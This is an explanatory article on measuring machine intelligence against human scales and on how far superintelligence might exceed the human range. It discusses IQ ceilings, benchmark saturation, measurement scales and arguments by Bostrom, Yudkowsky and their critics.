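# Human-based measures of intelligence and the possible extent of superintelligence

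## What it means to measure intelligence against humans

A human-based scale of intelligence is a measure whose units, reference points or top score come from human performance. The best-known example is IQ, which compares a person's test performance with other people's. Most measures of artificial intelligence (AI) are also human-based. Examples include the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's writing from a person's, and benchmark tables that list a human score alongside those of AI systems. These scales are useful because people have a fair idea of what other people can do and want to know which human tasks a machine could take over.

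It is less clear how informative these scales are once a machine has surpassed the best people. Calling a machine "smarter than any human" sets a minimum for its ability but no maximum, just as "heavier than any human" describes both a horse and the Moon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others argue that human intelligence takes up only a small part of the possible range. If they are right, machines that are "smarter than any human" could differ enormously in ability. The phrase gives a fairly precise idea of a machine's ability only if the best human minds are already close to the limit.

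### Superintelligence, AGI and ASI

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea of superintelligence to I. J. Good, a statistician and colleague of Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

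Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all fields of interest, and most later writers use this definition. Bostrom has also given a looser version, which the computer scientist Yorick Wilks discussed in a lecture at Gresham College (2019). It requires a superintelligence to "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in many very general fields of thought, and Bostrom concedes that the wording is vague. The first version compares the machine with humans in virtually all fields, while the second compares it with the best humans now alive in many fields, and neither quantifies "greatly".

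Yudkowsky's short 2016 reference article *Superintelligent* uses finer grades. Within a given field, a machine can be subhuman, par-human (about as good as most people), weakly superhuman (better than everyone most of the time), strongly superhuman (better than everyone by a significant margin) or optimal. A superintelligence is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive field. Only "optimal" is defined without reference to people. It means that no better performance is possible, and people can reach it in some games, such as tic-tac-toe, where a superintelligence could not beat a careful human.

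Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares the definitions of several AI companies, all of which measure AI against people, and notes that the route to AGI depends on whether the machine has to match people or exceed them, and whether it has to do so at all tasks, most tasks or just some.

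A few definitions of AGI don't refer to humans. Legg proposed the term AGI as a title for a book that Ben Goertzel was editing, and the book's definition requires self-understanding, self-control and the ability to learn to solve new problems. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, Goertzel says the focus later moved to "human-level" AGI because a human gives researchers something concrete to test against. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects that definition because narrow products such as the iPhone also earn billions. It instead compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten cognitive abilities, each worth 10% of a total score, and 100% is AGI.

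Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is machine superintelligence, and its definitions also use humans as the benchmark. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks AI systems by percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system, at the top level, outperforms 100% of humans, and a general system at that level is an ASI. A machine would therefore get the same label whether it outperformed every living person narrowly or by a wide margin.

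*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher bar. To count as ASI, a system has to outperform well-coordinated groups of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it has to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The imagined experts may use only the technology and learning of 2010. Without a fixed date, the human standard would keep rising, because people with better tools and better education can do more. In the extreme case, people could match any ASI by building an ASI and asking it for the answer.

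It is therefore hard to say which people all of these definitions should use for comparison. People differ in upbringing, schooling and tools, and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or a way to add up abilities. For these reasons, *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison that cannot serve as a theoretical definition. This seems logically right, but a result for a stated group of people on stated tasks is still informative, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of how far a system is above or below those people in intelligence.

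### Comparison with others and comparison with a standard

Psychologists who design tests distinguish norm-referenced scores from criterion-referenced ones. A norm-referenced score shows where someone stands in a population. An IQ of 100, for example, is the population's average, however able that population is. A criterion-referenced score shows what someone can do, regardless of how many others can do it. Houck (2022), *Criterion-Referenced Scoring Compares Performance to a Standard*, gives the example of the test for a driving licence, which everyone who knows enough to drive safely passes. FairTest's *Criterion- and Standards- Referenced Tests* describes a driving test that instead ranks candidates against one another. Half of them would score below the midpoint, even if they all drove well.

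The difference lies in how the score is read, not in the test itself, as the education researcher James Popham stresses in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). Suppose a school year's spelling lessons cover 250 hard words, and a pupil can spell 90% of them. The 90% is a criterion-referenced result. The same performance might put the pupil at the 98th percentile, the 78th or the 30th, depending on how well the other pupils spell. Popham credits the distinction to the psychologist Robert Glaser, who introduced it in 1963 after working with teaching materials so effective that nearly every student scored close to the maximum and ranking them no longer meant much.

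Norm-referenced scores also depend on a population that can change. OpenStax's *Measures of Intelligence* describes how the periodic recalibration of IQ tests revealed the Flynn effect, the tendency of each generation to score higher than the one before. James Flynn doubted that the higher scores mean younger generations are more intelligent.

Much of the current work on measuring AGI is norm-referenced. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculating the percentage of people each system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties. They warn that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, since no practical sample captures the full scope of human ability. "Smarter than any human" is the highest possible score of this type, with the whole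 species as the sample.

Criterion-referenced scores can keep rising past the best human. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of short-term memory, which a tester can measure by how many two-digit numbers someone remembers. That count still makes sense for a machine that remembers a billion. But it has no common unit with a score for, say, how well the machine monitors its own thinking, so these scores can't be added up into an amount of intelligence.

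Their remedy is modeled on horsepower. James Watt used the horse to fix a unit of power, and the unit then applied equally well to mills and light bulbs. A scale can therefore take its unit from a living creature and still measure things far beyond that creature. An intelligence scale can use people to fix a unit in the same way, but if it instead counts how many people a machine has beaten, it can't measure any further once the machine has beaten everyone.

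### What "twice as intelligent" would require

Horsepower also allows statements that a ranking does not, such as that one engine is twice as powerful as another. The psychologist S. S. Stevens worked out which statements each kind of scale allows, and today's terms come from his *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). Three kinds of scale matter here, and the examples come from *S. S. Stevens Revisited*.

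An ordinal scale gives only an order. On the hardness scale for minerals, for example, a higher number means a harder mineral, but the numbers do not show how much harder. Any relabelling that keeps the order is just as good, so the ranks 1, 2, 3 could equally be 1, 2, 300.

On an interval scale, the differences between values are also meaningful. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. The ratios between the temperatures change, however, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. This happens because the zero point of each scale is a convention, and moving it changes every ratio.

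A ratio scale, such as length or temperature in kelvins, has a true zero, so only the size of its unit is arbitrary. If one object is twice as long as another in metres, it is also twice as long in feet. An interval scale can be changed from *x* to *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive, but a ratio scale can only be changed from *x* to *ax*. Multiplying by *a* leaves the ratio *x*₁/*x*₂ the same, but adding *b* changes it. The ratio of two differences, (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/(*x*₃ − *x*₄), stays the same on both scales, because *b* cancels and *a* divides out.

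"Twice as intelligent" is therefore meaningful only if intelligence has a ratio scale. IQ is not a ratio scale. RIOT IQ's *Understanding IQ Scores* (2025) explains that a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as smart as a person with an IQ of 70, because an IQ of zero does not mean no intelligence. IQ may not even be an interval scale. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists standard scores, which include IQ, as interval with a question mark.

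Romero and colleagues try to build ratio scales for AI. They estimate the share *p* of the world's population that would succeed at a task and set the task's level at *L* = −log*_B*(*p*), where the base *B* depends on the ability in question. With a base of 10, a task that one person in a hundred can do is at level 2, and a task that one in ten thousand can do is at level 4. A task that everyone can do is at level 0, which gives the scale a true zero. Level 4 is therefore twice level 2, but the doubled quantity is the logarithm of how rare success is among people. Whether the task also takes twice the ability is a separate and hard question.

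### Three claims about the human range

The human range is the span of ability from the weakest to the strongest human performers at a task. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible one. Arguments about superintelligence often conflate three claims: that the human range is narrow, that the headroom is large, and that machines will cross the human range quickly, with little time between the first AI that matches a weak human performer and the first that beats all humans.

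These claims need different kinds of scale. "Narrow" and "large" describe distances, which have no meaning on a purely ordinal scale because relabelling can stretch or shrink any gap. The claim that the human range is a small fraction of the possible range compares two differences, so it needs an interval scale but not a ratio scale. Measuring how quickly AI crosses the human range takes only a ranking and dates. For example, we can record the year a chess program first beat a weak club player and the year one beat the world champion without any view on how far apart the two players are.

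Evidence for one claim need not support the others. The human range in tic-tac-toe is narrow, since nearly all adults who think about it play about equally well, yet nothing can play better than they do. The range in mental arithmetic is wide, and a pocket calculator is still far ahead of the best person. If the smartest and least smart people are close together compared with the distance from a person to a mouse, then the human range is narrow relative to what lies below it, but this doesn't show how much lies above it.

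The same caution applies to speed. The time a machine takes to cross the human range is the width of the range divided by the machine's rate of progress, so a quick crossing may come from a narrow range or from fast progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on computing hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of AI algorithms by 3. Multiplied together, these give a little over elevenfold annual growth in "effective compute", which they round down to tenfold. This is incomplete evidence about the rate of progress, because nobody knows how compute converts into ability. If each equal step in ability takes ten times the compute of the last, tenfold growth gives one step a year. The figures don't show how smart machines can get in principle, which Genewein and colleagues treat as a separate question from how quickly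 they will get smarter.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the human range is narrow and the space above it is large. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems count, but they stress that physics and the theory of computation limit any mind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that general intelligence can be reduced to a single quantity without arbitrary choices. If they are right, there is no single scale on which the human range could be narrow or the space above it large. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can already understand anything that can be understood. If so, machines could be faster and remember more, but they could not grasp anything that no human could. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter define intelligence without reference to humans, as an agent's average success across all computable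 environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also rejects human performance as the natural reference point and proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently a system learns new skills, including skills outside the human domain.

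## The argument that human intelligence is a small part of what is possible

*Transhumanist Values* (2003), an essay on using technology to improve human beings, contains an early version of the argument that has little to do with machines. Bostrom writes that the thoughts, feelings, experiences and activities open to people "presumably constitute only a tiny part of what is possible". He argues that biology limits the minds of all other animals, and he sees no reason to think that humans are an exception. Chimpanzees cannot understand what it is like to be human, with our ambitions, philosophies and complicated societies. Humans may be just as unable to imagine the lives and concerns of much greater minds, and may be incapable of whole levels of understanding.

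Bostrom argues that humans lack the brainpower for some of what greater minds could do, in the way that they cannot visualize a 200-dimensional hypersphere, or read, remember and understand every book in the Library of Congress. He does not claim that greater minds would do things no computer could do in principle, or that they would have concepts no finite sentence could express. A hypersphere is the set of points at a fixed distance *r* from a center. A student can write down its equation in 200 dimensions, *x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*₂₀₀² = *r*², and calculate with it, but nobody can picture the hypersphere as they picture a ball. The library holds more than one person could read in a lifetime or remember. Deutsch's objection starts from this kind of case, since a person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation that a machine can.

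More tentatively, Bostrom suggests that philosophers have failed to settle many of their traditional questions because humans are not smart enough to answer them. He may be right, but the questions could also remain unsettled because they are confused or because no evidence could decide them.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom adds an argument from evolution. He calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", in a passage reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth. He writes that they filled that niche because they got there first, not because they were especially well suited to it. He also writes that a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds" from a less human-centered point of view.

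### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, summarizes the book's three ways in which a mind could exceed a human one. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when it gains members or organizes them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, and Bostrom compares its advantage over people with people's advantage over other animals. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Quality superintelligence*, his definition also requires it to be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

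Speed is the easiest of these to picture. A passage on organism.earth describes an emulation, a computer simulation of a brain, that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological brain. Bostrom estimates that it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in half a day. The arithmetic supports this, since three seconds would give it a little over eight hours of thinking time and a four-hour afternoon about four and a half years.

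According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Bostrom counts firms, academic communities, countries and humankind as a whole as existing examples of collective intelligence, and he thinks machines should be compared with humanity's combined ability as well as with individuals. Genewein and colleagues consider what would happen if single AI systems stopped improving near the human level while computing power kept growing. Developers could then run perhaps millions of copies, and the group might become superhuman even though no member was a genius. It is an open question how many kinds of problem such a group could solve. For example, according to the reading group's guide, someone who thinks ten times faster might find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

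Speed and group size both have ratio scales, so "ten thousand times faster" has a definite meaning. Quality has no such scale, and according to the guide's notes, it isn't obvious how to multiply it by a particular factor. Much of the disagreement about how far intelligence could exceed the human level, including Deutsch's objection, is therefore about quality. Bostrom expects that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, which gives them all the same "indirect reach", but a fast mind can design a qualitatively better one only if a better one is possible.

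### Yudkowsky's scale and Hofstadter's reply

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* presents the argument in two drawings. The first shows intelligence as it appears in everyday life, on a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. The second shows a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end of a line that continues a long way to the right.

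He thinks people draw the first line because they deal socially only with other humans, so all the minds they meet and have to compare lie between those two ends. He also repeats the researcher Carl Shulman's observation that some academics who discuss transhumanism seem to space a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot, an average human, a college professor, a "transhuman" and Einstein evenly along the line, which puts even the enhanced human below Einstein.

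Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw Yudkowsky's drawing at the Singularity Summit in 2006 and disagreed with it. "I think Einstein should be way off on the right," he said. Yudkowsky was speechless. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, because he had read about Jupiter Brains, computers the size of a planet, when he was twelve, and expected to find something like them on the right of the line. He admits that this is "generalization from fictional evidence". Science fiction can introduce such minds to people who have never considered them, but it is not evidence that they could exist.

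Some of the essay's other points do not depend on fiction. Yudkowsky argues that human brains are adapted to hunting and to arguing over shares of the meat, and he compares Einstein's success at physics to building the fastest car ever made out of Jello. People have trillions of synapses, yet they need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. He also calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, a person awake for sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month. The multiplication example is good evidence that brains are inefficient at arithmetic. The calculation about insights is weaker, because those five minutes may follow months of preparation.

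Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Goertzel (2015), in a review essay also titled *Superintelligence*, finds that nearly all of the book's core ideas appeared in Yudkowsky's writing earlier or at about the same time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

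### The argument as a list of premises

Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Human thinking depends on the brain, an organ with particular limits on its size, speed, memory and energy.
2. Other possible minds need not have those limits.
3. Humans were the first species able to start a technological civilization, so they are probably near the minimum intelligence this requires.
4. All humans have nearly the same brain design, so the cleverest and the least clever are close together in ability.
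5. A mind without the brain's limits could be far more intelligent than any human.
6. Therefore, the human range is a small part of the possible range of intelligence.

The claims about the brain's limits are the most secure. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls the brain "an extremely specific and limited organ" and lists its constraints, including cell count, energy, signaling frequency, memory and the reliability of its parts. Some or all of these would not apply to other possible brains or to artificial systems. He also cites as evidence the differences in ability among people and between species, and the machines that approach or exceed human performance at tasks such as calculation and game-playing. Bostrom wrote on the website Edge in 2009 that human brain power, unlike the speed of light, is not a fixed constant. Scientific American's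 *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Bostrom's book, agrees that no natural law makes humans the upper limit of intelligence.

This is a strong case that a mind could be better than the best human mind, but it doesn't show how much better. Similarly, we can know that a running record can be broken without knowing whether the fastest possible time is a tenth of a second faster or a full minute faster.

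### What "a small part" could mean

Nobody can say that something is a small part of a whole without knowing what the whole is and how to measure it. Bostrom's 2003 essay treats the whole very broadly, including lifespans, moods and senses, and mentions animals with sonar or a magnetic sense of direction. An animal that navigates by sonar has experiences that humans cannot have, but it need not be smarter than a human. So the human share of all possible experience could be minute even if no mind could reason much better than a human.

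Humans can also be compared with the set of all possible minds. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats minds as computer programs, each corresponding to a number, and shows that there are infinitely many of them. If one different fact makes a different mind, then copying a mind whose favorite number is *N* and changing that number to *N* + 1 produces a new mind, and this step can be repeated forever. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, which is a vanishing share of an infinite set.

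*Artificial Fun* (2016) starts from this tiny human share and concludes that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones. This does not follow, because any finite group is a vanishing share of an infinite set, including the first trillion superintelligences. The proportion of superhuman minds also depends on the order in which one counts. Suppose we make endless copies of one human-level mind and one superhuman mind, with each copy differing only in its favorite number. If we count one copy of each in turn, half of the minds are superhuman. If we count nine human-level copies for every superhuman one, only a tenth are, although both counts eventually reach the same minds. Listing all programs in numerical order would fix one way of counting, but that order depends on the programming language used to encode the minds as numbers.

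Yampolskiy has a second way to produce infinitely many minds, which supports the opposite conclusion. He adds a delay after each step of a mind's computation, of one nanosecond for the first mind, two for the second and so on. However slow a human is, only finitely many of these minds are faster and infinitely many are slower. Counting the minds in this family would lead us to conclude that nearly all possible minds are slower than people.

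Yudkowsky's drawing seems to need a scale of ability that gives distances. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the term "linear model" of intelligence for the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on a scale of ability. Even if that assumption is right, a ranking does not determine how far Einstein should be from the others. If a chimpanzee scores 10, the village idiot 90 and Einstein 100, the two humans are close together, as in Yudkowsky's drawing. If each score *x* is replaced with 10^(*x*/10), the chimpanzee still has 10, but the village idiot has a billion and Einstein has ten billion, so Einstein is far to the right, where Hofstadter wanted him. Both sets of numbers give the same order, so unless there is a reason to prefer one of them, Yudkowsky and Hofstadter have no real disagreement about distance.

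*An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes the philosopher David Chalmers's proposed threshold for "AI++" as intelligence that exceeds the most intelligent human's by at least as much as that human's exceeds a mouse's. The paper notes that this definition needs a rigorously defined scale of intelligence, and considers that achievable. Until someone has built and justified such a scale, the comparison with a mouse suggests a large gap but doesn't quantify it.

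### Whether brain design tracks ability

Yudkowsky does name a quantity, which is distance "in the space of brain designs". In *My Childhood Role Model* he points out that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most by some "engine tweaks". But a chimpanzee has all of these parts too. If chimpanzees are much further from humans in design, the difference must lie in size and wiring, which a list of parts leaves out.

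Similarity in design may also be a poor guide to similarity in ability. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) argues that two systems may perform about equally well although they differ greatly in their senses, memory, energy use and speed. It suggests placing minds in a space where a point's magnitude represents overall competence and the distance between two points represents how alien they are to each other. Points on opposite sides of a circle centered on the origin are far apart but have the same magnitude, so a machine could be extremely unlike a person and no smarter.

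Conversely, a small change in design can make a large difference in ability. Deleting one character from a program can stop it from running. So even if Einstein's brain differed only slightly from the village idiot's, the difference in what they could understand might be enormous. It is reasonable to argue that most of the work of designing a mind goes into abilities that everybody has, including the village idiot, such as talking, recognizing objects and guessing what other people want, and that Einstein only added to these. The argument is less convincing about what a mind can achieve, because the village idiot could not have discovered general relativity.

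Yudkowsky adds that a chimpanzee could not tell Einstein from the village idiot. That is probably true, but it may only reflect the chimpanzee's limits. People who don't know the rules of chess cannot tell a club player's game from a world champion's, even though the champion is a much better player.

The drawing makes most sense as a claim about how much work it takes to build a mind. On this view, someone who can build a village idiot has nearly everything needed to build an Einstein. This suggests that AI should cross the human range quickly, and in 2025 people disputed whether it had. A quick crossing would not show how far above the human range intelligence can go.

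### What arriving first shows

The evolutionary argument relies on timing rather than brain design. Suppose a species needs some minimum intelligence *T* to start a technological civilization, and evolution raises intelligence slowly and in small steps. Once a species passes *T*, its culture develops much faster than its genes change, so it has a civilization before evolution can raise its intelligence far beyond *T*.

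Bostrom's figures for economic growth, also on organism.earth, illustrate how fast culture can change. In early prehistory, human productive capacity took on the order of a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC, after the Agricultural Revolution, the same growth took two centuries. The world economy now grows by that amount about every ninety minutes. Evolution has had very little time to change human brains since growth accelerated.

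However, the argument works only if intelligence was the last thing missing. Yudkowsky gives the age of *Homo sapiens* as roughly a hundred thousand years, and people farmed for only a small part of that time. If the earliest humans were already smart enough, they must have lacked something else, such as a better climate, a larger population or more accumulated knowledge. Evolution could have raised their intelligence above the minimum in the meantime. Large evolutionary steps would also weaken the argument, since a single step could have taken a species well past *T*.

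Even if humans are close to *T*, that would not show how far the possible range extends above it. If *T* were just below the highest intelligence possible, humans would be both the least intelligent species able to start a civilization and nearly as intelligent as any mind could be. The phrase "the stupidest possible species" compares humans only with other species that could have started a civilization, not with the highest intelligence possible.

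The argument removes one reason for thinking that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence. Humans could be the smartest animals on Earth because they were the first to reach this level, so their position does not show that evolution has taken intelligence as far as it can go. *Plenty of Room Above Us* similarly describes the human level as an accidental marker left by evolution rather than a natural plateau. This leaves the upper limit unknown, but does not show that it is far above the human level.

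### An unknown upper limit and a distant one

According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom concedes in his chapter that we don't know how smart a biological or synthetic mind could be, but he is confident that synthetic minds could be much more intelligent than biological ones. These claims are compatible, because we can know that the limit is far above human intelligence without knowing where it is. He supports the second claim with the advantages of digital hardware and software, such as faster components, better memory and easy copying. These advantages are evidence of higher-quality intelligence only to the extent that more computation produces better thinking.

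*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues, without relying on claims about hardware, that if AGI is possible, superintelligence almost certainly is too. If AGI were possible but superintelligence were not, even the most optimized algorithms could not exceed human intelligence in every domain. The limit for all machines would then be the level that humans happened to reach, which would be a strange coincidence.

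The coincidence argument is a good reason to doubt that the limit on intelligence is exactly at the human level, but it is much less informative about how far above humans the limit is. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence has a ratio scale and that the limit is somewhere between one and a thousand times the best human's intelligence. If every value in that range is equally likely, the chance that the limit is more than ten times the human level is 99%. If the limit is equally likely to be between 1 and 10 times, between 10 and 100 times, or between 100 and 1,000 times the human level, the chance is two in three. Someone who expects steeply diminishing returns could reasonably give a much lower figure. Not knowing where the limit is gives us no reason to choose one of these assumptions over the others.

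A limit near the human level would also be less of a coincidence if people and machines ran into the same obstacle. In a 2015 comment that Brundage quotes, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio saw mathematical and computational reasons why AI might one day hit "a kind of wall" because of exponentially growing complexities. Human intelligence may face the same wall, which could also explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than humans, are not superintelligent. If Bengio was right, computers might become as smart as people and have quicker access to more knowledge without becoming superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. He presented the wall as a hypothesis and said that nobody knew enough to do more than guess.

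A simple game illustrates the kind of growth he had in mind. If a player has thirty possible moves at every turn, looking *n* moves ahead means checking 30*ⁿ* lines of play. Making a computer a million times faster would let it look only about four moves further in the same time, because 30⁴ is 810,000.

Genewein and colleagues point out that provably perfect chess would require an exhaustive search that even a superintelligence could not carry out, yet programs play extremely well with a tiny fraction of that computation by using heuristics and approximations. For many problems, nobody can tell how good an approximation will be without finding it and running it. Theoretical limits on computation therefore seldom show how close people are to the best performance achievable in practice.

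Genewein and colleagues also discuss another reason AI might stay near the human level, which their co-author Alexander Lerchner calls the "abstraction barrier". Current systems learn mainly from text and other material that people have already organized into human concepts, so they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues think a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton, would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. They consider it an open question whether this barrier exists. If it does, it would limit machines that learn in this particular way, but not all possible minds, since humans did form those concepts.

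## What happens to human-based scales above the human range

A machine could be far above the human range without today's scales showing how far. Most of these scales have a ceiling, above which they cannot tell performers apart. On a human-based scale, the ceiling tends to be at or near the best human performance. The cause varies by scale, and only some causes can be removed.

### IQ and the size of the population

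An IQ score is a rank converted into points. A test publisher gives the test to a sample of people, puts their results in order and fits the order to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. Someone who does better than about 97.7% of people is two standard deviations above the mean and has an IQ of 130. Higher scores quickly become rare:

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | Share of people at or above it | Expected number among 8.2 billion |
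|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 187 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 | 11 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 260,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,350 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 195 | 6.33 | 1 in 8.2 billion | 1 |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion | 0.1 |

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the top-ranked person would be about 6.33 standard deviations above the mean. That is an IQ of 100 + 15 × 6.33, or about 195, and no rank in the living population corresponds to a higher IQ. Counting all of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would raise this maximum only to about 201.

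Real tests become unreliable much sooner. A sample of 2,000 people should contain about three with an IQ above 145 and probably nobody above 160. Scores beyond that depend on assuming that the bell curve keeps its shape where the publisher has no data.

A machine that outperformed every living person would therefore have an IQ of "above 195", whether it was slightly or vastly better than the best human. Someone could extend the scale to give it a higher score, but we would learn very little from the number. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines we knew that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, and he concludes that we would still have no idea what it could do. It might not even have the general intelligence of a normal adult, because it could be a collection of special-purpose programs that are excellent at answering test questions but can do little else. An IQ of 6,455 is about 424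 standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, a score that high would occur about once in 10^38,980 people, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms.

Bostrom's point about special-purpose programs also applies to scores within the human range. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, so an IQ score based on a few dozen puzzles helps to predict how well a person will do at school. A machine's abilities may not go together in the same way, so an IQ of 120 might be almost no help in predicting what else a program can do.

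### Percentages and win rates

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions that a system answers correctly. This score doesn't depend on a population, but it cannot exceed 100%. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, shows how quickly AI systems can approach that limit. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5%. In September 2026, the news outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier and had solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, and even a system vastly better at mathematics could now score only 2.4 percentage points higher.

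A test stops distinguishing between systems even before they all score 100%. Suppose a test has 50 questions, and one system gets such questions wrong once in a thousand tries and another once in ten million. The weaker system has a 95% chance of a perfect score, since 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95. The two will usually get the same score on a single run, although the weaker one makes ten thousand times as many mistakes.

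Human experts often score well below 100% on tests, which seems to leave room for measuring superhuman performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Romero and colleagues report that experts in the relevant field average about 70% and leading models score 85–88%. The models clearly answer these questions better than a typical expert. But a group of experts would probably do better than one, and a lead of 15 to 18 points does not show how much better the models are at science.

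Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that scores on any benchmark usually put AI systems in the right order, but that equal steps in score need not be equal steps in ability. Lewis gives the example of making scientific breakthroughs, where any success at all would be transformative and a better success rate would matter much less. If Lewis is right, the rise from 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath is good evidence that models improved, but it doesn't show how much.

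Win rates against human experts have the same ceiling. A program that wins every game against the best human players has a win rate of 100%, and so does a much stronger successor. Elo ratings avoid this because they can also include games between machines.

Test designers usually respond to a saturated benchmark by writing a harder one. This works as long as somebody can write the questions and check the answers. But Romero and colleagues point out that a human score on the old test is not very useful once a harder one replaces it. Genewein and colleagues favor "benchmark stitching", which combines the results of different systems on different tests. Systems that took both an easy and a hard test connect the two, so the combined scale can continue past the point where people fail every question. But its unit is still a statistical convention, and Lewis's objection applies to it too.

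### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, to complete each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, for example, the task's length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

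P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the task's length and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the time horizon.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks on average, but its chance on each task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

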